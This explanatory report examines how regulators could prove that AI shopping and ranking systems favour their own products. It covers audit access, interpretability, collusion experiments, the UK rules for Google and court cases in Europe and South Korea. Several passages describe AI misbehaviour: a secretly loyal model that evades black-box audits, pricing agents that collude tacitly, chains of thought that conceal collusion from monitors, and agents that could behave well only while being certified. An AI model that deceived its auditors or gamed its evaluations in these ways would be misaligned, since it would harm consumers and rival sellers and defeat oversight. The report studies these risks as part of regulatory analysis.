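In 2026, the OECD reported a suggestion by Hagiu and Wright that opaque AI systems may justify a right to audit after the fact, or compulsory disclosure covering models, training data and algorithms, instead of new bans on conduct. The OECD also argued that suppliers and users must be able to rely on an explanation to challenge a decision. For systems that act with little human control, it suggested basing responsibility more on design choices and oversight than on intent. Under that approach, records of how a company chose the system's reward would matter even if nobody had meant to harm a rival.

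### Is outside access ever enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the general argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so the results depend on which inputs the tester chose. A developer who knows the test can correct the answers on those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers who can't see inside the system also can't study its components separately.

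Querying a model is an especially weak way to prove that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a model that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor with only outside access can do no more than collect cases in which it did not. Showing that the model's activations do not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence, since the model could hardly act on a difference that is absent from its activations. A retailer could similarly defend itself by showing that no trace of who sells a battery reaches the model, though the regulator's expert would ask how thoroughly the retailer had searched.

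Casper and colleagues attach equal importance to "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, training data and internal test results. Investigators can use these records to trace a problem to a deliberate choice and to see how the developer responded on discovering it. A regulator who has to prove that the developer knew about the problem may find them more useful than the weights.

Later work has supported parts of this argument. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a secret loyalty into a model. Outside tests missed it unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, and seldom caught it even then, but a check of the training data found the examples responsible. A competition authority usually knows whom to suspect, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a clean outside test as proof that a model is unbiased. However, this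 loyalty appeared only in narrow circumstances. A bias that shifts many sales has to show up in ordinary shopping questions, where an outside tester is much more likely to find it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that caps on the number of queries may also prevent outside evaluators from getting statistically significant results. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but researchers and users often see behaviour that does not emerge in controlled tests.

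*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which Casper contributed, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for checking safety and security claims. The levels were not designed to prove competition cases, but they are useful because the paper states what kind of concealment an auditor would miss at each depth of access.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could still miss |
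|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and limited internal information | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months, with partial access to internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to models and training data | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody foresaw |

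In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately and that level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Developers usually grant deeper access through private contracts, which let them influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, and an investigating authority could not accept those terms.

### When to believe an explanation of a model

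Even an investigator with full access can find a real pattern inside a model and misread it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an interpretability claim must meet three conditions before anyone uses it to evaluate a model. It must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism on each run and the finding holds when the inputs change. It must also be predictive, so that investigators can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

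One example is a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. Suppose a neuron, one of the model's small computing units, drives that choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. The model would be assuming that doctors are men only if the neuron represents the profession.

The battery case could easily run into the same problem. If every house-brand listing in the test is also a bestseller, an internal signal behind the recommendation might represent either ownership or popularity. Ownership would support a finding of self-preferencing, while popularity is the company's innocent explanation. To distinguish them, the investigator could predict how the assistant will treat a bestselling rival and a new house-brand battery with no sales history, then test the prediction. The investigator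 still needs a behavioural evaluation to confirm the internal finding, but can use that finding to choose which evaluation to run.

Lee and colleagues grade four common families of methods, and none meets all three conditions. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a concept from a model's activations, passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of simpler features, fail on reproducibility. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, a feature linked to refusing requests in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

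Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a more demanding scale called TRUST. Its five tiers ask for progressively stronger evidence:

1. The AI system performs well at its task, and the explanation matches how the system works and is useful to the people who need it.
2. Independent experts check the explanations, ideally without knowing which are genuine and which are controls.
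3. Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and different readers understand them in the same way. ("Bias" means one thing to a statistician and another to a regulator.)
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some where researchers already know the right answer.
5. The explanation leads to a new prediction or action, and events in the real world confirm it.

Sanchez and Yu connect these tiers to contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision. They warn that an unreliable explanation is counterproductive because it creates a false sense of security.

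Sanchez and Yu apply the scale to four methods. The best performer, graded "robust" on three tiers, analyses collections of decision trees in biology, not language models. Two methods for explaining language models, CD-T and SPEX, got no better than "partial" on any tier. Yu helped develop all four methods, so the low grades are more persuasive than the high ones. Researchers used CD-T to explain a model that scores prostate cancer from pathology reports. It identifies a circuit of components through which the computation flows, but Sanchez and Yu object that a circuit is not a clinical reason, and that there is no clear evidence that doctors can consistently translate one into the other. This criticism would matter in court because a judge would probably find the translation no easier.

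### Cost, trade secrets and usefulness in court

Opponents of inside access first cite its cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the deepest audits several million dollars a year. The DRCF considers a deep technical audit unnecessary in most contexts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that outside access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit, carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access.

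But the estimates by Brundage and colleagues cover broad examinations of AI developers. A regulator with one question about batteries can begin with the system prompt and a sample of logs, and pay for specialists only if these leave the cause unclear.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. A leaked ranking formula would help competitors and make it easier for sellers to game the rankings. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or in a secure room on the company's premises. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock version of the model for the company to run on the real one. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, both standard in financial auditing, would add legal protection. The technical safeguards are imperfect because some combinations of internal data could let an outsider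 reconstruct parts of the model.

The most serious objection to interpretability is that it may produce nothing a court can use. Even its supporters concede much of this. Orgad and colleagues say that many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token, and that most methods require weights that the leading companies keep private. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat results from internal techniques as indicators of a cause, not as automatic proof, because in large models these results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

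This objection is strong against evidence from weights and activations but much weaker against prompts, logs and records of how the company chose its rewards. A judge who doesn't understand neural networks can still understand a prompt that tells the system to mention the house brand first.

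## The case for relying on documents, market effects and duties on the firm

A prompt that tells an assistant to mention the company's own brand first is persuasive evidence partly because a person wrote it. Sceptics of model evidence would look for other records, such as the email requesting that instruction and the sales figures that followed. Where the records are incomplete, they would require the company to show that its system complies, so that the regulator doesn't have to work out what the model is doing.

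### Emails, contracts and sales figures

Suppose that a month before the marketplace launched its assistant, a product manager there wrote that the assistant had to sell more of the company's own batteries. The message has a date and an author whom lawyers can question. It is direct evidence of what someone at the company wanted, which no study of the model's weights can supply. Design documents can show which alternatives the engineers rejected, and contracts can show whether rival sellers had to buy advertising to appear in the assistant's answers.

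Regulators can likewise use sales data to estimate effects. Suppose rivals' battery sales fall by 12% in the three months after the launch. Demand may have dropped for all products, so the regulator also looks at light bulbs, which the platform doesn't sell under its own brand, and finds that other sellers' bulb sales fell by 4%. The 8-percentage-point difference is an estimate of what rivals lost because the platform had a battery brand to favour. It is a good estimate only if battery and bulb sales would otherwise have moved together, which the regulator can check against earlier years.

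Documents can be missing because careful employees don't write incriminating messages and others may delete theirs. A deeper problem is that when a system finds a harmful strategy by itself, there was never anything to write down. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in price-fixing.

### Collusion without an agreement

Collusion means that rivals coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level. In the United States and many other jurisdictions, an authority has to show that the rivals communicated. If each firm merely watches the others' prices and declines to undercut them, economists call it tacit collusion, which is largely legal, although consumers may pay just as much.

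*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from a machine-learning conference, attributes the tolerance of tacit collusion to a belief that people can hardly sustain it. People who do coordinate usually leave a trail, because they have to justify their decisions in meetings, emails and text messages. The US Justice Department's 2024 case against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, also rested on communication, in that case the sharing of confidential data through the software. Two AI agents that see only each other's prices would leave no such evidence.

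In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington considered how the law could deal with pricing algorithms that learn to collude. An authority could examine the algorithm, or run it under chosen market conditions and study the prices it sets. The position paper argues that only the second method, simulation, works for reasoning agents, which write out a chain of thought before they act.

Its main experiment puts two copies of a small open model in competition with each other. The model has 7 billion parameters and learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model. Each copy sells a product that costs $1 to make and sets a new price in each of 300 rounds. With the paper's default settings, the first seller's sales in a round are

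q₁ = 100 × exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A cheaper product wins more customers but not all of them, and the 1 at the end represents people who buy neither.

Because the researchers know this formula, they can calculate the prices and profits under competition and monopoly. If each seller picks the best price given the other's, both charge $1.473 and earn $22.30 a round. A monopolist selling both products would charge $1.925 and earn $33.75 on each. The researchers measure collusion by the profit gain, which is the agents' profit above the competitive level divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. Agents told only to maximise profit earned $27.36, so their profit gain was (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44.

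| Instruction or intervention | Average price | Profit gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.442 (± 0.136) |
| Maximise profit, with an explicit suggestion to collude | $1.782 | 0.611 (± 0.095) |
| Maximise profit, with a warning that behaviour will be monitored | $1.619 | 0.278 (± 0.179) |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.188 (± 0.283) |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 0.013 (± 0.350) |
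| Maximise profit, with internal steering towards competition | $1.494 | 0.013 (± 0.042) |

The first row is the most troubling for a regulator who relies on documents. Both agents started near the competitive price and could not communicate, and their instructions contained nothing incriminating.

The instruction to avoid collusion raised prices almost to the monopoly level. The paper attributes this to the agents becoming less rational, which is consistent with the results. Their profit gain fell to 0.188, with an interval that includes zero, and the definition of a cartel pushed the price above the monopoly level. The higher prices would hurt consumers, but they are weak evidence of collusion. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, responded better to such instructions.

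Even the figure of 0.44 is not conclusive evidence of coordination, because both agents would also earn more than under competition if they merely overestimated the best price. An investigator could check for coordination by forcing one agent to cut its price, then watching whether the other retaliates and later returns to the high price.

### Why the paper rejects written reasoning as evidence

An agent's chain of thought looks like the AI equivalent of an internal email, so the researchers tested whether it would reveal collusion. They replayed earlier games to find the 50 moments that most raised future profits and the 50 that most lowered them. They used these moments to derive a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to the model's activations to push it towards collusion or subtract to push it towards competition.

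Steering raised the profit gain from 0.013 to 0.781. But when a language model read the agents' reasoning, its average estimate of the likelihood of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. The researchers repeated the test with a panel of seven models, and none of their estimates tracked the change in behaviour.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought with no sign of collusion does not prove that a pricing agent isn't colluding. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is worthless, because the researchers had altered the model's internals to produce the mismatch. In their other experiments, explicitly telling the agents to collude had a significant effect on what they wrote. Investigators should therefore still ask for the reasoning logs, though how faithfully they reflect a model's computation is a separate research question.

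The experiment also does not rule out Harrington's other option, examining the algorithm. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that strongly controls its pricing, which suggests that the internals contain information missing from the text.

### Certify the agent or audit its prices

The paper concludes that the law should presume a firm intends to collude when it lets such an agent set prices, unless the firm rebuts this with behavioural evidence. An agent would need a certificate before it could make market decisions. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train for them. Examiners would test the agent against a variety of opponents and judge it by its prices and profits, ignoring its stated reasons. The certificate would cover a fixed prompt template, and further training or an added system prompt would void it.

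One objection is that this holds software to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully follow a rival's price. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult and courts can't verify it, and that AI agents remove the difficulty. That answer is reasonable for an agent that has been found to collude in tests, but a presumption about every reasoning agent goes well beyond the experiments, which mostly used one small model in a simple market.

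Unlike a real market, a simulated one also has a known competitive price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) avoids simulation by auditing the prices a seller actually charged. It builds on *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which proposed that sellers collect data to prove that their algorithms are plausibly non-collusive, without revealing the code.

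Their audit estimates "calibrated regret", which is roughly how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one. A seller that competes has low regret. If both sellers in the simulated market above charge $1.90, each earns about $33.70 a round. Either could earn about $40.26 by cutting its price to $1.65 while the other stayed at $1.90. A seller that keeps passing up that extra money has high regret and fails the audit.

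Hartline and colleagues also show that a seller can cheat by claiming higher costs. If the seller says each unit costs $1.50 to make instead of $1, $1.90 becomes its best price and the regret disappears. The regulator would have to establish what the product reasonably costs, and would probably have to go back to the company's accounts to do so.

### Duties that already exist

European and British law already place some of this burden on the largest platforms. Article 8 of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to demonstrate that they comply and requires their measures to be effective. It doesn't specify what kind of evidence is enough.

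Britain's rules for Google are more detailed. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to impose rules of conduct without finding that the company broke the law. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated 17 June, gives the reasons for one such set of rules, which takes effect on 17 December.

The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It covers unpaid results in ordinary search and in Google's AI-written answers (AI Overviews and AI Mode), but not advertisements. Google must apply "the same, objective criteria" to its own products as to equivalent products from others. It may not consider whether a publisher (anyone who puts content on the web) buys advertising from Google or has refused to let Google's AI features use its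 content.

The CMA's *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes* explain that Google may fill a feature such as its flights box entirely with its own material, but must place the box on the page by the same criteria as everything else. The designation excludes Gemini, Google's separate chatbot. OpenAttribution's *Fair Ranking CR*, a response to the consultation, warned that AI Mode could come to resemble Gemini and so fall out of scope.

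New features are exempt from the equal-criteria rule for up to six months while Google works out how useful they are. Google must show that the exemption was no longer or broader than strictly necessary, and it can apply for more time. The Professional Publishers Association, quoted in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* (2026), objected that this gives Google too much freedom while AI is quickly changing how people find content.

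### Changes that Google can explain

Google must also give public notice before it makes a "material change" to its ranking. The notice period is 30 business days if publishers can take specific action in response, such as altering their sites. It is 15 business days for a "significant and explainable change", meaning one that may cause large shifts in ranking and for which Google can say what is changing and why.

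Google had suggested a category of "significant explainable updates" during the consultation, and the CMA adopted almost the same wording. As a result, Google owes no advance notice of a change that causes large shifts if publishers can't act on it and Google can't explain it. The CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary* records that a key concern for publishers was Google's "core updates", broad revisions of the ranking system whose effects they did not understand. Some of these will count as explainable, and the CMA gives a recent one as an example. But as Google uses learned models for more of the ranking, it may be able to explain fewer of its changes, and would then have to announce fewer of them.

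The reporting rules partly close the gap. Under the CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* (2026), Google must describe to the regulator the changes it judged not to be material and outline its reasons. The equal-criteria rule also applies to unexplained changes. But publishers would still learn of such a change from their traffic figures.

The compliance reports must include the methods and results of any audits, and enough data and internal documents for the CMA to check whether Google has complied. A named officer must declare that he or she took reasonable steps to make sure each report is complete and accurate. The first report is due on 17 January 2027.

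The CMA originally proposed an independent audit of Google's starting position, and several publishers and travel companies supported the idea. Google called the audit unnecessary and offered to lead one itself. The CMA settled for an implementation plan that sets out Google's internal policies, technical monitoring and oversight. It can still demand information or commission an expert report if it has concerns. Even so, Google will give the first account of whether it treats its own products fairly, and Google (2026) says it already does.

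### Presumptions from product liability

Private claims are another way to deal with a company that holds all the evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on compensation for defective products and extends them to software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but Baird (2026) found in September that only three member states had finished writing it into national law.

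A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists three situations in which the court then presumes that the product was defective:

- the company refuses to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

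A further presumption applies when complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect, or to prove that it caused the harm. The court must then presume the missing element once the claimant shows that it is likely. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish this difficulty. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

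None of this helps a shopper who overpaid for batteries or a rival who lost sales because, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, the directive covers harm to people and not lost money. A broader law seems a long way off. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for AI liability rules after an earlier proposal was withdrawn, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over the idea.

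The directive is still an attractive model for competition cases. A rival could use a paired test from outside the platform to show that self-preferencing is likely, and the platform would then have to disclose its logs or lose on that issue. But an innocent company may be unable to explain its own model well enough to rebut the presumption. Legislators may accept that risk more readily for compensation than for fines, which can reach billions of euros.

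### The firm's proof may be another test

A duty to demonstrate compliance leaves open what the company should demonstrate. The Professional Publishers Association objected to the CMA's decision to judge Google by its processes rather than by ranking outcomes, because a rule that looks neutral on paper can still lower a site's ranking. The criticism is fair when a learned model does the ranking. A written policy of equal treatment shows what the company intended, but only measurements of the rankings can show whether the model follows it.

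Those measurements are behavioural evaluations, with the usual problems of sampling and wording, but the duty means that a weak test hurts the company's case instead of the regulator's. Suppose the marketplace runs a paired test to prove that its assistant treats identical batteries alike, and the house brand wins exactly 50% of the time. With an effective sample of 345, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 55%, so the company has not ruled out an advantage of almost five points. To narrow the interval to between 48% and 52%, it would need an effective sample of about 2,400. If answers to the same question template are as similar as in the earlier battery example, that means roughly 350 templates, run 20 times each. The duty makes the company pay for this larger test, which a regulator would have to pay for if it had to prove bias.

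The company also knows its system and may choose the test, so it can run several and report the one that went best. The CMA's demand for details of any audits partly guards against this. It is harder to deal with a system that can detect the test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compares this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, and warns that an agent could price competitively during certification and return to colluding afterwards. The agent's reasoning might show no sign that it had detected the test, so the paper suggests reading the model's activations to estimate whether it treats the situation as an evaluation. An examiner who wanted to rely on behaviour alone might therefore still need access to the model's internals.

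## Have tests of algorithms carried competition cases?

Certificates for pricing agents are only a proposal, but competition authorities were investigating ranking algorithms well before chatbots gave shopping advice. They have tested what an algorithm puts first, what users click on and what happens to rivals' traffic. Authorities have proved important parts of cases with such tests, but the tests have been much less useful for proving why a company ranked things as it did. Courts in Europe and South Korea have drawn opposite conclusions from fairly similar evidence.

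### What the Commission measured in Google Shopping

Google Shopping compares offers from online sellers, as do rival sites such as Kelkoo and Twenga. The European Commission began receiving complaints in November 2009, and in 2017 it decided that Google had abused its dominance by combining two practices. Google showed its own comparison results in eye-catching boxes at or near the top of the page. It showed rivals only as ordinary blue links, which its "adjustment algorithms" tended to push down, while the boxes were exempt from those algorithms. One of the algorithms, Panda, downgraded sites whose content resembled that of other sites.

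The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced the decision, lists among the evidence 5.2 terabytes of real search results from about 1.7 billion queries. With a sample that large, it would be hard for Google to argue that the Commission had picked only a few convenient queries. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four of Google's results.

The Commission used click data to show that a result's position affected how many clicks it received. On desktop computers, the ten ordinary results on page one received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top one received about 35%. The first result on page two received about 1%. These figures alone are weak evidence, since people may click on the top result simply because it is the best. But moving the first result down to third place reduced its clicks by about half. The result was as relevant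 as before, so the change in position must have caused the drop.

The Commission also had company documents, including one from 2006 in which Google admitted that "Froogle simply doesn't work" (Froogle was the service's original name), and it sent questionnaires to several hundred companies. It accepted Google's criteria for relevance but objected that Google did not give rivals the same position and display as its own service, so it did not have to show that the ranking code was biased.

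### The experiments Google relied on

Much of the argument in court was about the effects of Google's conduct. Google said its boxes had not caused rivals to lose significant traffic, and that its own service gained clicks because people found it useful. Google relied on four experiments, which the General Court (2021) described in its judgment on Google's first appeal.

| Experiment | What it compared | What Google concluded |
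|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences analysis by Google, 2004 to 2014 | Rivals' traffic in countries with the boxes and in neighbours that got them later or never, such as France and Belgium | Traffic followed similar trends, so the boxes had no effect |
| "Bing Answers" experiment by Microsoft, at the Commission's request, 2011 | Users of Microsoft's search engine Bing with and without similar product boxes | The boxes made a trivial difference to comparison sites |
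| "Ablation" experiment by Google | Google users with and without the shopping boxes | The difference was a small percentage of rivals' total traffic |
| "Bing Algo" experiment by Microsoft | Bing's normal ranking and one that swapped the most relevant results with less relevant ones | Users noticed immediately and Microsoft stopped after a week, so clicks follow relevance |

The General Court found the ablation experiment insufficient because it changed only one thing. That feature, along with the use of real users and a control group, makes the experiment look especially strong.

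Suppose a rival receives 100 clicks a day from Google. Panda pushes it down the page and leaves it with 20, and the box then takes 2 of those. If Google hides the box from some users, the rival gets 2 clicks back, so the experiment measures a loss of 2 when the rival has lost 82. The comparison between countries has the same flaw, because the adjustment algorithms were running on both sides of it. The Commission had also objected that traffic in the paired countries was already developing differently before the boxes were introduced, which Google denied.

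Google replied that demoting sites was lawful, so the other 80 clicks should not count against it. The court answered that neither practice was unlawful alone and that the abuse lay in combining them. The only proper comparison would therefore have been with a market in which Google did neither, which may not exist.

This answer depends on how the Commission framed its charge. If it had challenged only the boxes, Google's experiments would have been close to the right test, and the Commission might well have lost. An expert who tests a shopping assistant could also make the mistake of testing only part of the conduct at issue. Suppose the charge is that the catalogue search and the model together demote rivals. A label swap leaves out the search, so it could show almost no bias and still miss most of the harm.

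### What the courts accepted instead

The General Court did not require the Commission to construct a full counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the conduct. The Commission could show that rivals' traffic fell as the practices spread and support a causal link with other evidence. It was then up to Google to cast doubt on that link.

The supporting evidence included statements from nine groups that ran comparison sites, including eBay. Within a year, eBay's sites had lost about 30% of their traffic from Google's ordinary results in the UK, 40% in France and 55% in Germany. The Commission also plotted traffic against the Sistrix Visibility Index, a commercial measure of how often and how high a site appears in Google's ordinary results. For most of the sites it charted, traffic and visibility fell together. The German site idealo.de did not decline, and Google explained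 that it had never applied Panda to that site. This fits the Commission's account well, although a single exception is weak evidence.

The court rejected the comparison between countries, but it used Google's raw figures as evidence against Google. The figures covered 40 services, and traffic to most of them had fallen significantly from 2011 onwards.

The evidence was less clear in some countries. Total traffic to rivals stayed stable in Italy and the Netherlands. In Denmark and Poland, the figures showed a fall only when the Commission excluded one large service in each country. The Commission responded with a second analysis and found that rivals' share of the traffic fell in all 13 countries, even where their clicks increased. In the Czech Republic, for example, rivals' clicks nearly tripled between 2011 and 2016 while their share dropped from 73% to 47%.

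The two sides also disagreed about which clicks to count. In the UK, monthly clicks to rivals fell from about 25 million to 5 million between 2008 and 2016, while clicks to Google's service rose from zero to about 350 million. The 350 million includes clicks on advertisements in the boxes, which took shoppers straight to a seller. Google wanted to count only clicks that led to its separate shopping page. By that count, it had sent several times more traffic to rivals than to itself. The court treated the boxes as part of the shopping service and accepted the Commission's count.

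Even by that count, rivals lost 20 million clicks a month while Google gained 350 million, so most of Google's gain cannot have come from clicks that rivals used to receive. The court pointed out that rivals might have shared in the growth if Google had treated them equally. That is plausible, but no experiment measured how much they would have gained.

Google's best alternative explanation was that shoppers had come to prefer marketplaces such as Amazon. The court accepted that this was possible. But Google could not separate the effect of better marketplaces from the effect of its own algorithm changes, so the explanation did not break the causal link.

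The Commission lost on its claim that the conduct also harmed competition in general search. It had argued that revenue from shopping helped to pay for Google's search engine, but it had not analysed how large that revenue was or what difference it made, and the court called this part of the case speculative. The Commission had a large body of data, but it was about a different market and did not help prove effects in general search.

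The rest of the decision stood. Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping case* (2025) notes that the Court of Justice's September 2024 judgment is final. According to *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, an analysis of that judgment, the court applied a workable standard that let the Commission prove its case without a full counterfactual analysis.

### Five changes out of dozens

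The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) has based its cases more directly on how companies changed their algorithms, and has fared much worse in court. In January 2021 it fined Naver, a large South Korean search company, 26.6 billion won (about $18 million). The KFTC found that Naver had altered its shopping search between 2012 and 2020 to favour sellers on Smart Store, its own marketplace. The Seoul High Court upheld the fine in December 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 16 October 2025.

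Kim & Chang, the law firm that represented Naver, gives a detailed account of the ruling, though the account presumably emphasizes the points its client won. The KFTC had relied on five changes to the algorithm, and the Supreme Court objected that the agency had selected them from dozens. The KFTC also knew that Naver had studied how its changes affected what shoppers saw. The court held that search companies routinely do such studies, so they did not prove that Naver intended to exclude rivals.

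The objection about selection is a good one. Suppose a company makes 40 changes, and each is as likely to help its own sellers as to hurt them. About 20 will help, so a regulator could easily find five that do, even if the company has no plan. The KFTC could have answered the objection better by running every version of the algorithm on the same set of past searches and measuring the combined effect on Smart Store. An expert who compares successive versions of a shopping assistant should do the same. Selection is less of a problem when a dated message states the purpose of each change, because the regulator doesn't have to infer intent from the pattern.

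The Supreme Court also wanted firmer proof of harm. The High Court had found it enough that anticompetitive effects could not be ruled out, but the Supreme Court required a specific concern about effects in the market for online marketplaces. Rival marketplaces had kept growing and new ones had entered. The High Court had not properly examined whether Smart Store grew because of the algorithm changes or because it competed well in an expanding market.

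Google Shopping involved almost the same uncertainty, because nobody could separate the effect of the algorithm from the appeal of Amazon. The court in Luxembourg held that uncertainty against the company, while the court in Seoul held it against the regulator. The two courts also applied different law. Bizhankook, a Korean news outlet, likewise reports that Korea's Supreme Court did not regard self-preferencing as illegal in principle, and Kim & Chang stress that a dominant platform has no general duty of equal treatment.

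The Supreme Court also rejected the KFTC's deception claim. Naver had told shoppers which factors went into its default ranking and let them sort by price or number of reviews instead. A company can still break the law with a deceptive algorithm, but it does not have to publish its commercial reasons for a ranking.

South Korea's Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seoul High Court, where it resumed on 30 April 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*). It has also dismissed the KFTC's allegations about Naver's video service (MLex, *Naver wins legal battle in algorithm-bias case in South Korea*). Ruling-party lawmakers and the KFTC responded to the shopping judgment by calling for new legislation (Lee and Lee, 2025, *South Korean lawmakers rally behind platform bills after Supreme Court's Naver ruling*).

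### Taxis, own brands and restaurants

Kakao Mobility has more than 90% of South Korea's taxi-hailing app market, according to Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Antitrust Litigation 2025*. Some drivers on its app belong to its franchise, Kakao T Blue. In February 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found that Kakao had designed its dispatch algorithm to favour them, and imposed a fine that came to 27.1 billion won.

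The dispute centred on drivers' acceptance rates, as Asia Business Daily's *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility* explains. A rule that favours drivers who accept more calls is neutral as written, but it benefits the franchise if franchise drivers accept more of the calls they are offered. It might also benefit passengers. The wording of the rule therefore doesn't show whether the company wanted reliable drivers or an advantage for its own fleet.

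The Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the accompanying order on 22 May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. Kim & Chang, which also acted for the company in this case, says the court found the two groups of drivers too different to compare because they worked on different terms. The KFTC had not specified the disadvantages that other drivers suffered, and its figures on their lost business included variables unrelated to Kakao's conduct.

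The first of these findings matters most for anyone planning a paired test. In a test with invented batteries, the tester makes the products identical, but in a live market a court may decide that the two sides were never comparable. Even a large, precisely measured difference then proves nothing. The KFTC appealed to the Supreme Court in June 2025 (Lee, 2025, *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*).

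The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found that from February 2019 until July 2023 the online retailer Coupang's search had constantly put at least 64,250 of the company's own-brand and directly sold products first, according to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*. The KFTC attributed this to manipulation of the algorithm and adjustments to the ranking. It also found that Coupang had used reviews by its own employees to make its brands look better, as Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Files Lawsuit Against Fair Trade Commission's Fine* reports. The KFTC fined Coupang 162.8 billion won.

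Coupang says its rankings reflect what shoppers want. The number of products alone does not refute this, since popular products would also stay at the top. The employee reviews are more damaging because they do not depend on how anyone interprets the algorithm. Coupang's appeal was still under way in June 2026, when both sides claimed that the Naver ruling supported them (Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*).

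Japan has had a similar dispute over restaurant scores. In 2019 the review site Tabelog changed its scoring formula, and a Korean barbecue chain's scores fell. The chain sued the site's operator, Kakaku.com. The Tokyo District Court awarded it damages in June 2022, but the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in January 2024. Comparing scores before and after a sudden change of formula is a fairly clean test. It can show that the new formula hurt chains, but the court still had to decide whether the site had a legitimate reason for the change.

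### Outside audits and Amazon's own records

Journalists and academics have also tested large platforms on their own initiative. In 2020 The Markup ran more than 15,000 popular queries on Google and found that Google's own products and direct answers took up 41% of the first page on a mobile phone. This figure doesn't show how much of that space rivals should have had, because a box with a dictionary definition, for example, takes up space without necessarily displacing a comparable service.

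The Markup's 2021 investigation of Amazon was closer to a test of self-preferencing. It ran about 3,500 popular product searches and checked whether Amazon's brands ranked higher than their ratings and review counts would predict. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, the economists Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay instead used data from volunteers' browsing. Scripted searches are easier to repeat, but volunteers' data include any personalization by Amazon. In either case, Amazon could argue that the data omit some measure of quality that explains the rankings.

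US legislators cited The Markup's work on Amazon when they accused the company of misleading Congress, but no competition authority is known to have based an infringement decision on any of these audits. This is probably partly because an authority can demand better data, and partly because an audit of results pages cannot show what the company knew.

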